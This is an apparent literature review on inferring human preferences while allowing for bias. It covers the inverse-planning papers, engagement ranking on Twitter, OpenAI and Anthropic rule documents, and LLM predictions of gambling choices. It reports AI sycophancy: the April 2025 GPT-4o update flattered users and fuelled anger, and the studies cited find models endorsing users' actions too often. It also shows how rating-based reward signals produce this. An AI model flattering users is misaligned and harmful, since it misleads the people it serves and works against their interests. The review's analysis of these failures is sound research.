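Twelve people tried it on *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Most crashed often without help. The algorithm found that their play would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. With its help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

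This is some of the better evidence in this literature, because real people did better and felt more in control. The method depends on step 1, though, because Reddy and colleagues found that learning the beliefs usually became too difficult when the algorithm didn't know the goals. Even with a known goal, one task isn't enough, because the algorithm can then explain anything the player does by supposing that they think every button leads straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules this out. Everyone could assume that players of the game wanted to land between the flags, but nobody can safely assume what a stranger wants for dinner.

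More recent work traces false beliefs to forgetting. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) simulated people who look at an object in one room of a small maze and must then walk to the matching object elsewhere. At every step they may forget what they saw. Those with a 70% chance of forgetting go back to check, while those who forget everything guess without looking.

The algorithm tracks both how forgetful a person is and what they currently remember, so it can recognise that someone who turns back may have forgotten something rather than changed their mind about where to go. Within 100 steps, its average error in estimating the chance of forgetting was below 0.01. An assistant that used these estimates mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful people which way to go, since they would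 have forgotten a reminder immediately.

This is a sensible way to match help to a person's difficulty. But the simulated people forgot in exactly the way the algorithm assumed. Zhu and colleagues also gave the assistant each person's goal, so it only had to infer why people failed to reach it.

### Putting the error in planning

People who know all the relevant facts can still fail to think far enough ahead. For example, they might leave the house without their keys and lock themselves out. The Boltzmann model can't represent this well, because it makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value, regardless of how hard it was to find the better one.

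*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes people who plan a few steps, act, then plan again. They can also do something they didn't intend, such as dropping a block, or briefly confuse their goal with a similar one. To infer a person's goal, the paper's algorithm simulates the mistakes someone might make while pursuing each possible goal.

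In one game, a character collects coloured gems from behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The character uses a key on the first door to the red gem without first collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the next door. Human judges and the algorithm both inferred that the character wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the first door, even though it could no longer reach that gem. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the character could reach without a key.

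In the other game, a character stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and produces "paer". People guessed "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". Across the two games, the algorithm's judgements had correlations of 0.87 and 0.86 with the average human judgements. The designers made its task much easier by giving it a list of three gems or five words to choose from. "Paer" looks like a mistake because it isn't on the list. If the list had included made-up words, "paer" might have been the intended word.

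People can also differ in how much they plan. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) inferred this together with people's goals in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. Suppose someone in a maze goes to an orange star when both an orange and a blue star are easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the way to the orange star is complicated. They probably still prefer orange and can't see how to get there. An assistant that knew this could give them a hint at the first turning.

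One method treats planning as a search that the person can stop at any time. The algorithm runs the search once and records which action the person would choose after one step of thought, after two steps, and so on. It can then find the stopping point that best explains what the person did.

In simulated mazes, the method almost perfectly recovered how far each person looked ahead and predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. But Jacob and colleagues had generated those moves with their own model. On real chess games, the method predicted about 44.2% of moves, less than one percentage point more than a method that didn't vary the amount of planning. In a game about describing colours, the difference was smaller still, and the Boltzmann version did better in one comparison.

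The estimates of planning were more informative than the predictions. In chess, the estimates rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as expected if they measured how much players thought. An assistant could use such an estimate to decide who needs a hint, even if it hardly improves the predictions. The researchers assumed that everyone was trying to win, so a parent letting a child win would appear to have stopped planning early.

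### Learning the error from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried having a neural network learn how people plan in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what a person would do. Once the network has learned how someone plans, the algorithm can use that person's behaviour on a new map to infer the rewards that would have produced it.

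Shah and colleagues knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that data alone wouldn't be enough. They assumed that people plan in the same way on similar maps. This still allows the reversed explanation, in which people want the opposite of what they pursue, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- **People are close to rational.** The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner. The algorithm then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.
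- **Some goals are known.** The network learns how the person plans from 7,000 maps with known rewards. The algorithm then infers the rewards on 1,000 others.

They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people, including perfect planners, hyperbolic discounters, people who looked only a short way ahead, overconfident and underconfident people, and noisier versions of each. The table shows how often each method predicted a perfect planner's moves on new maps, and how much of the available reward an assistant would earn by planning well for the inferred goals.

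| Method | Moves predicted, perfect planner | Reward earned, perfect planner | Reward earned, average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with no assumption of rationality | 72.4% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Learned, starting close to rational | 63.6% | 88.5% | 86.4% |
| Learned, with some goals known | 62.0% | 86.9% | 89.5% |
| Exact rational planner, not learned | 25.7% | 98.1% | 71.9% |

The model that predicted best was almost useless for helping people. It earned 2.6% whichever kind of person it observed, which suggests that the network learned to reproduce their behaviour but inferred rewards that gave the assistant almost no useful information. This resembles the indifferent planner in the proof.

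The exact planner predicted moves only slightly better than guessing among the five available, partly because several moves are often equally good. It still inferred the perfect planner's goals, because it correctly assumed that the person planned perfectly. With a noisy version of the same person, that assumption was false, and the exact planner earned only 8.7% of the reward.

Both learning methods that made an extra assumption did better on average than methods that assumed one fixed kind of person. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the network planned much less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, and a better one would reduce that loss, but it would still need an assumption about rationality or be given some goals from another source.

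### Helping while still unsure

An assistant can help before it has worked out what a person wants and how they go wrong. The one De Peuter and Kaski designed in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives advice while it is still learning both. "Zero-shot" means that the assistant has never seen the person tackle this problem before.

The assistant suggests an action, such as adding a museum to a day trip. In its model, the person first picks the best action they can think of, then switches to the suggestion if it seems better to them. The assistant uses whatever the person does to update its beliefs about their tastes and biases together. It chooses suggestions by simulating many possible people and looking ahead, so it may make a suggestion partly to learn from the person's response.

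In the day-trip test, simulated tourists chose from 100 sights, and about half of the tourists refused to consider sights more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski treated this as anchoring on the existing plan. From the 18th interaction onward, advised tourists had better trips than those whose assistant first learned their tastes and then planned for them. In a second test, simulated shopkeepers decided how much stock to make, and some overestimated or underestimated demand. They earned 185.5 on average with advice and 123.7 without it. An assistant that knew their goals and made all the decisions earned 187.6.

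A person can ignore a bad suggestion, which is an advantage of advice that these scores don't fully capture. A version of the assistant that could also change the trip directly got good results sooner, partly because it could bypass a tourist who refused to consider distant sights. But the model counted only a tourist's interest in the sights and the price of admission toward a trip's value, so it couldn't represent a dislike of long walks as a preference. Someone with a bad knee would look biased, and the assistant might add a distant castle to their trip to correct the supposed bias. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that letting the assistant change the trip directly gives up some of the safety of advice. They didn't test what happens when the assistant has the wrong model of how people decide.

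A refusal might also mean that a suggestion was too much trouble to check. A programmer may reject a complete rewrite of their code because reading it would take all day, even if the rewrite is excellent. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give the probability that someone accepts a proposal as

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ × g(d)]))

Here ΔV is how much better the proposal is for the person than what they have now, and d is how far the proposal departs from it. The function g turns d into a burden, ρ is how much that burden weighs on this person, and κ is how decisively they respond.

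### A worked example: dinners

Suppose someone never cooks dinner, and the assistant can propose that they cook one dinner a week or three. Let κ = 1, let the distance be the number of dinners that change, and let the burden be the distance squared. The assistant starts out undecided between two hypotheses about the person. A keen person gains 1 from each home-cooked dinner but finds big changes hard to assess, with ρ = 0.5. A reluctant person loses 0.5 from each dinner and has no trouble assessing changes of any size, with ρ = 0.

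| Proposal | Keen person | Accepts | Reluctant person | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dinners | 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −1.5 | 18% | −1.5 | 18% |
| One dinner | 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 62% | −0.5 | 38% |

An assistant that ignores the burden rates three dinners best, because their average value under the two hypotheses is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, compared with 0.25 for one dinner. But both kinds of people refuse three dinners 82% of the time, so the assistant could propose them every week for a year and still not be able to tell which kind of person it is helping.

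If the assistant proposes one dinner and the person says yes, its belief that they are keen rises to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.38) = 62%. It can then propose a second dinner, which is again a change of one, so the chances of acceptance are the same as before. If the person accepts three times in a row, the assistant will be 82% confident that the person is keen, and the person will be cooking three dinners a week.

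The normative assumption is in what the assistant tries to maximise. Zhu and colleagues have it maximise V and ignore the burden, because they interpret the burden as the effort of checking a proposal, which doesn't affect how good the dinners will be. But they chose the form of the burden partly because people resist larger changes to the status quo more strongly, and someone might resist because they like their present routine. In that case, the burden would be part of what the dinners are worth to them.

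| What the burden represents | Worth of one dinner | Two | Three | The assistant should aim for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of checking | 1 | 2 | 3 | Three |
| Attachment to the old routine | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | One |

A keen person's replies to the first proposal are the same on both readings, but later replies might help to distinguish them. If the person is attached to their original routine, the second dinner adds 1 in value but raises the burden from 0.5 to 2, so they accept it only 38% of the time, compared with 62% for someone who only finds big plans hard to check. But people get used to new routines, and if their attachment moves to whatever they did last week, they will accept each small step as readily as the second person. The assistant would then have led them, with their agreement every time, to a week they would probably have refused at the start, and it couldn't learn from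 more replies whether that was good for them.

In simulations, planning with the burden in mind gave an advantage when the burden was heavy, but not when it was lighter. People moved along a branching path towards a goal that the assistant had to discover, and the assistant could make five proposals. Under the heavy burden, 51.5% of people reached the goal with Zhu and colleagues' assistant. With the best alternative, which estimated the burden but looked only one proposal ahead, 21.5% did. Nobody reached it with an assistant that always proposed what seemed most valuable.

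Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, an assistant learns most about a person's burden from their reply to a proposal they will probably refuse. For the keen person, that means proposing about three dinners. But the result takes the person's preferences as fixed. In the example, the assistant doesn't know whether the person likes cooking, so it learns nothing from the same proposal.

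### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often harder to understand than an irrational one. They started from the standard equation for planning, which adds an act's immediate reward to the value of what it leads to, and changed one part at a time. For example, changing the probabilities of outcomes makes a person optimistic or pessimistic, and reducing the weight on later rewards makes them short-sighted.

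They then simulated people with each bias in 20 small random worlds, where the person had one of 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew exactly which bias the person had. For every type of bias except one based on prospect theory, biased behaviour revealed more about the rewards than rational behaviour did at some strength of the bias.

Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than rational behaviour does. In a driving example from Chan and colleagues, a rational driver behind slower traffic takes the same path whether or not they care much about speed, because that path is best either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't. An observer can therefore tell whether the short-sighted driver cares about speed, but not whether the rational one does. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases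 rational behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards, while a particular kind of irrational behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could.

These inferences depend on knowing the person's bias. When the observer treated a systematically biased person as rational with random error, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, if someone orders takeaways only because they are tired, an assistant that treats the orders as rational could conclude that they prefer takeaways, while one that ignores the orders would stay undecided.

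Chan and colleagues also found evidence that an observer can do better than this by getting the type of bias right, even if it misjudges the strength. This is encouraging because an assistant might reasonably guess that its user is short-sighted but could hardly know exactly how short-sighted.

Researchers tested the algorithms on simulated people, whose reward functions they knew. They could ask real people what they value, but they would then need a theory of how people misreport their values. If that theory were wrong, the test would confirm the wrong inferences.

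### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person is exactly right, so an assistant needs to know how much error it can tolerate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves a discouraging result and an encouraging one.

The discouraging result applies when acts vary continuously, such as how hard somebody presses a pedal. For any assumed model and any record of behaviour, there is a possible person whose way of acting differs from the model by as little as you like in every situation, and for whom the observed acts are the most likely ones. Yet the inferred reward function has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues cite similar work from outside this field by Owhadi and others, in which two nearly identical models led to opposite conclusions.

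The proof constructs a person who matches the model except in the exact actions on record. If the record shows them pressing a pedal down 31.7 millimetres, they have a special tendency to press it exactly that far, but not 31.6 or 31.8. Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely to exist.

The encouraging result excludes them. It requires the probability of each act to change smoothly as the person's values change, in a way that mathematicians call strongly log-concave. Roughly, if an act becomes less attractive as someone cares more about a thing, it can't become attractive again when they care about it even more. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because they have come to like chocolate more. Then

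average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

c measures how strongly the condition holds. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the person's real ones and is zero when they match. If somebody orders a takeaway on 70% of evenings and the model predicts 60%, D is about 0.022. The squared error is then at most about 0.09 on average if c is 0.5, and the limit is ten times as high if c is 0.05. Halving D halves the limit, so a more accurate model of the person gives a tighter guarantee.

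Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in small grids and *Lunar Lander*, and used data from real people playing the game. Small errors in the model of the person didn't produce large errors in the inferred rewards. The researchers note that the smoothness condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem. They also assume that only one reward function fits the behaviour best, which excludes cases where several fit equally well.

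For an assistant, the most important detail of the theorem is that D compares the person's behaviour with what the model predicts given their true values, not with what it predicts after an algorithm has chosen the values that fit best. Suppose Bob really wants to stop smoking but smokes on 95% of the occasions when he could. Given his true values, a model that treats people as rational apart from random error might predict 10%. D is then about 2, roughly 90 times as large as in the takeaway example. But if the algorithm infers that Bob loves cigarettes, the same model can predict 95% exactly. Accurate forecasts therefore don't show that the algorithm has inferred the right values, and nobody can calculate D without already knowing what Bob wants.

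Even a small error in the inferred rewards can matter a lot in a new environment. Hong and colleagues give no general limit on the harm from acting on a slightly wrong reward function, because some environments greatly magnify small errors. An assistant that slightly overestimates how much someone likes takeaways will do little harm by ordering dinner tonight, but it could do much more if the same estimate led it to recommend a flat without a kitchen.

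## What do chatbots and recommender systems count as the user's interest?

Most everyday recommender systems and chatbots have no explicit model of users' mistakes. Instead, their developers choose a signal for the system to maximise, such as clicks or approval, and the system treats whatever raises that signal as good for the user. Chatbot developers also write rules about how the model should treat users.

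### What people click on and what they say they want

In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and spending at least two minutes on a post. This is a form of revealed preference. Someone who spends two minutes on a post that infuriates them sends the same signal as someone who enjoys reading it.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like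 it. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers usually vary.

| Outcome | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 |
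| Happiness the reader feels | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so by that measure they preferred it. But their own answers showed hardly any preference for it, and they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order.

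Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the roughly twenty tweets they had collected. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't, then kept the top ten. This feed was less angry than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. An earlier study of Facebook had found that ranking by stated preferences reduced favouritism towards the user's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, not just an impulse.

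In a variation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced the hostility people saw without showing them more tweets from their own side. It also added the designers' own aim, less hostile politics, to what each user had asked for.

These results fit the theory of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people keep scrolling on impulse, but don't prove it, because someone might enjoy angry political tweets and be reluctant to say so in a survey. The third feed also drew on only about twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and the experiment examined what each feed contained at one moment, not the effects of reading it for months. Platforms rarely have survey answers like these, so engagement remains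 the main target for ranking.

### When users approve of flattery

Chatbot developers can ask users for a verdict more directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished.

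OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by having a model write responses, scoring them with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

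The effect of adding a signal depends on how much weight it gets. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about their plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. In this invented example, a candid answer scores 0.4 with users and 0.8 on the other signals, while a flattering one scores 0.9 with users and 0.5 on the other signals. The model learns to give the candid answer if users' scores get little weight, and the flattering one if they get a lot.

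| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Choosing a weight of 20% means treating most of the users' enthusiasm for flattery as something to ignore, rather than as a preference to satisfy, as a weight of 50% would, whether or not the developer has thought about it in those terms.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to cause the problem, so its account doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update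 because of the users' response. It later described this as "the wrong call", and promised to block future releases because of such doubts even when tests with users look good. So OpenAI's staff will sometimes have to decide that users are wrong about what is good for them.

Developers may also have to decide what counts as the user's interest for many people at once. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A reply that one person finds flattering may give another the encouragement they need.

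Controlled experiments support the idea that people approve of flattery even when it may harm them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, people received either sycophantic or less agreeable responses about conflicts with others, and in one of these they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The sycophantic responses left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

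A developer who trained on those ratings would get a more sycophantic model. It is a little less certain that the users were worse off, because the experiments measured what people intended to do, and someone who has been badly treated may be right not to apologise. But a model that sides with everyone can't distinguish that person from someone who is ending a friendship over a misunderstanding.

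### What the written rules ask for

OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy before the April update. Developers also decide what counts as a user's interest through such rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document called a constitution, and OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The comparison below uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) and the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI announced that edition's new guidance on wellbeing in its *Model Release Notes*, which list further revisions up to August 2026, mostly about teenagers and about how models should handle false premises and describe their own limits.

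| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate request | Interpret it "neither too literally nor too liberally" | Follow it unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction or seems to be a mistake |
| Deeper goals | Work out the aim behind the request, without assuming too much | Notice when an action depends on a guess about the user's goals, and ask if necessary |
| Wellbeing | Give weight to the user's long-term flourishing | Support ties to other people, and don't reinforce delusions |
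| Autonomy | Voice any concerns, then respect the user's decisions about their own life | Give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible |
| Reliance | Accept reliance that the user "would endorse on reflection" | Avoid encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant |

Anthropic and OpenAI both expect a model to look past the literal request. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, Askell and colleagues want it to point out any others it notices but not necessarily fix them, because the programmer probably wants the whole program to work. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and loses all their files. These cases are fairly easy, because almost no user would object to a model assuming that they want a working program or want to keep their files.

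The rules are harder to apply to the person who orders a takeaway every night. Under Anthropic's rules, tonight's order is an immediate desire, and the person has a right to make it. If they have also told Claude that they want to learn to cook, the constitution gives that statement extra weight. Askell and colleagues accept that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but say that the situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. Claude might therefore place the takeaway order and offer a twenty-minute recipe for tomorrow. The constitution doesn't specify how strong the wish has to be or how often Claude should mention it. In such cases, Anthropic generally prefers to explain the considerations and rely on the model's judgement instead of giving a formula.

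Asking what users would endorse on reflection is a version of asking what they would choose if they were better informed, so Claude usually has to predict their answer. Askell and colleagues offer "humanity's accumulated wisdom" as a guide. They write that people commonly see flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. This explicit normative assumption helps the model interpret ambiguous behaviour, but it relies on what people in general think, and an individual user may not agree.

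OpenAI relies more on what the user asks for. It describes the assistant as a tool and, to avoid being paternalistic, lets users override as many of its instructions as possible, even implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing.

OpenAI's guidance on human relationships belongs to a small set of "root" rules that no user or developer can override. Suppose a widower has decided, after careful thought, that he would rather talk to a chatbot each evening than join a club. Under Anthropic's test, his considered view counts in favour of the arrangement, though Claude should still show that it cares about him having other support. OpenAI's rule discourages the model from saying things that could deepen his emotional reliance, whatever he has decided. This makes OpenAI more paternalistic than Anthropic in this case. It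 may have good reason to be, because a lonely person can easily claim to have thought it over, and that claim is hard to check.

Both companies also reject engagement as a goal. Askell and colleagues want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. To keep that commitment, OpenAI has to know which time benefits users, and it can't learn this from session length.

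### Do models follow the rules?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that its models always follow its published rules. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models did "not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution, and promise that Anthropic will report such failures when it publishes details of its models. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates how well models follow their developers' specifications, concludes that significant gaps remain and cites the GPT-4o update as an example. In that case, OpenAI already had the right rule in writing but trained a model that broke it, after adding a reward signal that worked against it.

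OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company released an earlier version of its rules along with the prompts it used to test models against them. Outsiders can use these prompts to check whether a model follows a particular rule. Checking for a forbidden phrase is easier than checking whether Claude correctly predicted what someone would endorse after a week's thought, because the second check requires knowing what that person would endorse.

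### How rational do language models expect people to be?

A chatbot trained on human writing may also have picked up assumptions about how people make decisions. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to always choosing the gamble with the higher average payout than to people's actual choices. When the models inferred people's preferences from their choices, they agreed closely with human judges, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. An assistant that makes this assumption will tend to treat mistakes as preferences.

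Those models are several generations old, but later work gives some reason to think the problem remains. In the 2026 comparison by Binz and colleagues, training models to be good assistants made them slightly worse at predicting people, and the gap had grown in newer models. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides a more detailed example from an experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model. Without any information about a person, Claude correctly predicted 65% of their choices between gambles. After seeing 13 of the person's earlier choices, it predicted 74%, about as many as a standard expected utility model fitted to the same choices (75%). Claude and the utility model made the same prediction 80% of the time.

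Claude had more trouble with people whose choices broke the rules of expected utility. Ellis and Huang looked for four patterns of this kind, such as the common ratio effect, in which a person's preference between two gambles switches when both chances of winning shrink in the same proportion. Each pattern a person showed lowered Claude's accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points when it worked from their past choices. Claude was therefore least accurate in the cases where an assistant would most need to judge whether a choice was a mistake. This doesn't prove that Claude assumed too much rationality, since inconsistent people are harder for any model to predict.

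### Telling an assistant what you want, or showing it

An assistant can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from their behaviour. Ellis and Huang tested which works better, analysing results from 267 of the American adults they recruited online. Each person first chose one gamble from each of 13 pairs, with the average payout and other statistics on the screen. Then they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar gambles for them. They could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Real money depended on both their own choices and the agent's, so everyone had a reason to write helpful instructions.

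One copy of Claude received a person's past choices and another received their written instructions. Ellis and Huang counted how many of the 13 new choices each copy predicted.

| What Claude received | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 past choices | 74% |

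The past choices did better for 46% of people, the instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The average difference was three points, or less than half a question out of 13. But two past choices, if well chosen, were enough to match a person's instructions.

The instructions seem to have fallen short because people struggled to put their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude, which used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as they did. Ellis and Huang also let people pick which copy would act for them. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate copy, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. So letting users choose between "follow my instructions" and "learn from my history" on a settings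 page won't reliably get them the better assistant.

All of this assumes that a person's later choices are what they want. If someone wrote "always take the better average payout" and then impulsively chose a long shot, the copy that followed the instruction counted as wrong. The advantage of learning from past choices was also largest among people who often showed patterns such as the common ratio effect. It was about six points larger for people who showed all four patterns than for people who showed none. Learning from choices is a real improvement if those patterns are preferences that people struggle to describe, but if they are mistakes, part of the advantage came from repeating them.

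The same measure would give an odd result for takeaways. Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Help me cook on weeknights", and then orders in on 19 evenings out of 20. An assistant that learns from the record and orders every night would match 95% of their choices, while one that follows the instruction and plans a home-cooked dinner every night would match 5%. Ellis and Huang recognise this difficulty, noting that when people are tempted by immediate rewards, or want to look good in what they say, their true preferences may be unclear and it becomes harder to judge how well an AI agent did.

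Ellis and Huang also gave some copies both kinds of information, to test what they did when the two pointed to different gambles. Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that Claude did so more often because Anthropic's training puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals, though the two models differ in many other ways. A person whose words and habits conflict might therefore get different treatment from two assistants without knowing that either had chosen between them.

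### Testing an assistant's recommendations

Users could also apply the method to an assistant and work out its preferences from what it recommends. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, study when this is possible. In their model, an assistant receives a menu of options, may misread it, and recommends the option it ranks highest on the menu as it understands it. They assume that its misreadings follow one rule: if it considers an option on one menu, it still considers that option when others are added. So if it recommends pizza from a short menu and curry from a longer one that includes everything on the first, it must rank curry above pizza.

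Even with a full record, some of the assistant's ranking can stay hidden. Suppose a user likes curry best, then pizza, then salad. Whenever the menu has two or three of these dishes, the assistant recommends the user's favourite among them, so it looks perfectly aligned. But when salad is the only option, it recommends pizza, which suggests that it never considers salad. In that case, the recommendations don't show where the assistant ranks salad. It could even rank salad first, and then a software update that made it consider salad might lead it to recommend salad every night.

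Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations reveal the assistant's whole ranking under a stricter condition, in which the assistant understands one menu as containing another only if the first menu really does contain the second. The user can then compare that ranking with their own. Even so, the assistant might recommend things that aren't on the menu. The comparison also treats the user's ranking as correct, so an assistant that ranked cigarettes first for Bob would pass the test if Bob ranked them first too.

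An assistant that exactly shares its user's preferences may not be the most useful one. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) analyses an algorithm that narrows down a set of options before a person makes the final choice. People in the model have only a noisy sense of what they prefer. In some cases they do better with an algorithm whose preferences differ from theirs, because it makes different mistakes. Similarly, a friend with slightly different tastes might cross a tourist trap off a list of restaurants before a hungry traveller can pick it. The result is theoretical, and a friend whose tastes differed enough might also cross off the best restaurant.
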